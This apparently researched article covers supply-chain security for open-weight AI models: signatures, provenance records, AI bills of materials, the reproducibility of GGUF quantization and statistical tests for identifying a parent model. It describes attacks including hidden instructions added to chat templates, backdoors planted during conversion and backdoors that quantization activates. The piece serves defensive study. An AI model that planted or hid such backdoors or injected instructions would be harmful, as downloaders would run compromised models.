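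A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), because people treat templates and settings as editable. If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can change a separate chat template file without invalidating the signature. GGUF usually avoids this problem because it stores the template in the same file as the weights.

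### Who signs models, and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that Nvidia published that copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's release.

IBM signs its Granite models and publishes instructions for checking the signatures. *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as experimental. Versions up to 4.2 use a Sigstore identity and later ones use a conventional certificate, so users need a different procedure for each.

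Google worked with Kaggle, its own model hub, on signing models automatically under the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes this as an experiment and a prototype, so it is better evidence that a hub can sign uploads than that Kaggle routinely does. In June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, Hugging Face began letting automated build systems publish models without a stored access token. This leaves fewer tokens for attackers to steal, but it doesn't give downloaders a signature to check.

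Signatures also help only if someone checks them. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with their expected hashes, but the company's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the user. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes signature checks as mostly manual on the servers that download and run models.

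Ordinary software has the same problem despite many more years of practice. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 programs that download code libraries and found that only one, Go's, verified signatures by default.

### What a provenance record adds

If a volunteer signs a GGUF file, the signature shows who produced it but not which model they started from. With a system called in-toto, each party signs a record of the hashes of their input and output files. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains how these records form a chain. If a fine-tuner's record lists an output with hash A, and a volunteer's record lists A as the input and B as the output, a user whose file has hash B can trace it back to the fine-tuner. A project's owner can also specify in advance who may perform each step.

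SLSA, a set of software supply chain standards, specifies what a build record should contain, including the builder, the settings and the other components used. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a similar record for training that ties the datasets, code, software versions, training settings, hardware and logs to the hash of the finished model. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that developers publish signed claims of this kind.

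In December 2024, attackers compromised ordinary software from Ultralytics, which develops popular YOLO models. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the first malicious releases went through the project's own release process and therefore had valid provenance records. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. The records didn't identify the first releases as malicious, but they helped investigators work out how each release was published.

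A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. The two main software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe extending SPDX to datasets and the intermediate products of training in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas that an AI inventory covers: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance.

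Model pages often lack the information needed to complete an AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) automatically generated these inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The basic required fields were always complete, but details such as limitations and safety risks were often missing. Because the researchers created the inventories themselves, the study doesn't show how many publishers provide one.

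Parentage entries are also often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million Hugging Face models, 29.6% had a declared base model and 7.1% had declared training datasets. Some of the other 70.4% are original models with no base to declare, so the share missing a base model entry is smaller than that.

Official rules so far mainly cover software in general. Antipov (2026) reports in *CISA уничтожила эпоху раздолбайства в софте и заставила разработчиков рассекретить каждый байт* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 17 countries have updated their minimum requirements for software bills of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. According to Trent (2026) in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, most of the Act's other duties, including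 technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act mainly targets commercial manufacturers, so it probably won't require hobbyists to document their GGUF conversions.

### Three ways a converted model can be harmful

Suppose a publisher signs a full-precision model, and a volunteer converts it to GGUF, signs the new file and publishes a record of the conversion. The new file could still be harmful in at least three ways.

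| What went wrong | Checking the volunteer's signature | Repeating the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker altered the GGUF file after signing | Fails | Gives a different file |
| The volunteer tampered with the model while converting it | Passes | Gives a different file |
| The source had a backdoor that quantization activates | Passes | Gives the same file |

In the first case, an attacker breaks into the hub and adds a hidden instruction to the chat template. The file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker also replaces the signature, verification still fails for anyone who requires the signer to be the volunteer. If the attacker deletes the signature, only users who refuse unsigned files are protected.

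A signature wouldn't have exposed Mir2k's switch from clean to malicious templates. Mir2k controlled the account and could have signed both versions.

In the second case, the volunteer starts from a trustworthy release, plants a backdoor during the conversion and signs the result. The signature is genuine, but the conversion record is false. To expose this, someone else has to download the same source and repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the conversion as

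Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here W is the full-precision weights, θ the quantization recipe, C the calibration data, M the template and other metadata, and E the environment (the exact software build and hardware). If these inputs always produce the same file Q, a different hash proves that the published file isn't what the record describes. One honest person can rebuild the file, compare the hashes and publish the result for everyone. If honest conversions can produce different files, a mismatch may have an innocent cause.

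In the third case, an honest volunteer converts a doctored source and documents every step. The signatures are valid, and anyone who repeats the conversion gets exactly the same backdoored file, so making conversion more repeatable doesn't help. Liu and Tsai state that their method can't detect this attack.

If a volunteer adds random noise to a model before quantizing it, as a defence against such backdoors, the resulting file won't match the output of the standard conversion. The volunteer would have to record this step, including the random numbers used, or the precaution would look like tampering.

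### When someone can repeat a conversion exactly

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, can rebuild more than 96% of its software packages and get identical files. GGUF models are far less reproducible. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found model files they could assess in 198. None of the 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion by their criteria. The format has no standard field for the software build, though nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp. The source weights and any calibration data were available for at most 148 repositories.

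Someone who can work out the missing details may still be able to reproduce many of the files. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four Qwen repositories, all from a volunteer who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one file. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on an x86 computer and five on an Arm one. The two extra failures on Arm were harmless because the files used different bytes to store blocks of zeros.

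One missing detail was the recipe, which sets the precision of each grid of weights. A name such as Q4_K_M refers to a standard recipe, but the volunteer had stored some grids at higher precision than the standard. Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model with the full recipe, but none from the names alone. The recipe can at least be recovered from each GGUF file, whose header lists the precision of every grid.

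The other detail was how the software rounds its arithmetic. When a program calculates a × b + c, it can round after both the multiplication and the addition, or only at the end. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4. Rounding 1.44 to 1.4 first gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.04. During quantization, such tiny differences can change which grid of values the software chooses for a block of weights.

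The Arm build combined the two operations by default and the x86 build didn't. The two builds produced different files for three of the four quantization types tested, but a single compiler setting made all four match. The setting had almost no effect on quality in the one model where Liu and Tsai measured it. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750. A proposal to make the setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

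Calibration data is harder to reproduce. Many GGUF conversions use an importance matrix, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, to decide which weights need the most accurate rounding. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text with the same llama.cpp version. None of its 186 entries matched the original exactly, though the typical difference was only about 0.006%. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 grids of weights. A volunteer therefore has to publish the matrix itself and include its hash in the record. This identifies the calibration data but doesn't show that it is harmless.

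The file that Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce on either computer came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its calculations to the processor. They tried six combinations of hardware and software settings without finding a match.

An earlier step also needs to be verified. Developers usually publish safetensors, while these conversions started from a full-precision GGUF file that the volunteer had made. Liu and Tsai reproduced that first step exactly for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but couldn't reproduce its four-bit version. They hadn't tested the first step for the models whose four-bit versions they did reproduce, so no model in the study had a confirmed chain from the developer's release to the four-bit file.

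Accepting a near match is risky. An honest conversion on different hardware changed about 0.2% of the weights in one test, and Liu and Tsai showed that a small, targeted change can hide among such differences. Checking a random sample of the file doesn't work well either. If m of N blocks are altered and a verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

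where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A seven-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, about 810,000 checks are enough for a 95% chance of detection. If only one is altered, the verifier has to check 95% of the file and might as well repeat the whole conversion.

### Identifying a parent without a record

When there is no record, a model's behaviour can reveal its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a suspect model g and a possible parent f the same T short prompts and count how often they produce the same next token:

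μ = (number of prompts on which f and g agree) / T

They also compare g with unrelated models, because any two language models will sometimes agree. If g agrees with f on 60% of prompts but with each unrelated model on at most 40%, f is probably its parent. A statistical test checks whether the gap is too large to be due to chance, correcting for the number of models compared.

The researchers tested the method on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, it identified 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. Using more prompts identified more derived models but also produced more mistakes, because the method began to pick up weak similarities between models with related training. Among the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of derived models found from 56% to 77%,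 while the share of named parents that were correct fell from 95% to 92%.

The choice of unrelated models matters even more. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10% of the parents named in that group were correct, because the group included specialised models for subjects such as medicine and coding. The method works best for testing a parent that is already suspected, where nearly all positive results were correct, so it suits a hub that wants to confirm the base model an uploader has declared.

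Nikolić and colleagues didn't test the method against uploaders who try to disguise a model's parent. With open-weight models, a tester can also compare the weights directly, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Both approaches give evidence only about ancestry, because a backdoored fine-tune can resemble its parent as closely as a clean one does.

### Whether signing only shows whom to blame

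Signing arguably shows only whom to blame afterwards. The people who uploaded the five malicious GGUF models in November 2026 could have signed them all. Even Google (2025), which promotes model signing, says its guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. If the signer is a new account under a false name, the signature may not identify who is responsible.

Signing reduces the number of people a user has to trust. Without a signature, the user relies on the developer, the hub, and anyone who might have gained access to the files in between. If the developer signs the files and the user checks the signature, a break-in at the hub no longer matters. If someone independent has also reproduced a volunteer's conversion, the user doesn't have to trust the volunteer. The user still has to trust the developer, so neither measure helps if the developer is malicious.

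The stronger reply is that provenance records would help hubs recall backdoored models even then. In the earlier example, a volunteer converted a doctored fine-tune into nine GGUF versions. Once researchers discover the backdoor, a search for the fine-tune's hash would find exact copies but none of the nine, because each has its own hash. If every conversion record listed the source's hash, the hub could find all nine at once, along with any merges that used the fine-tune. Software developers already have a tool for this kind of search, GUAC, which Nesbitt describes. The records would also show that the volunteer had converted the model honestly, so suspicion would fall on the source.

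A recall works only for models that have records, and an attacker can leave them out. As long as most models have no records, a missing one isn't suspicious. But coverage could improve quickly, because a fairly small number of accounts publish many of the popular repositories. The 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers. Of the 19 model cards that gave a llama.cpp version, 18 came from two publishers who include it in their standard template.
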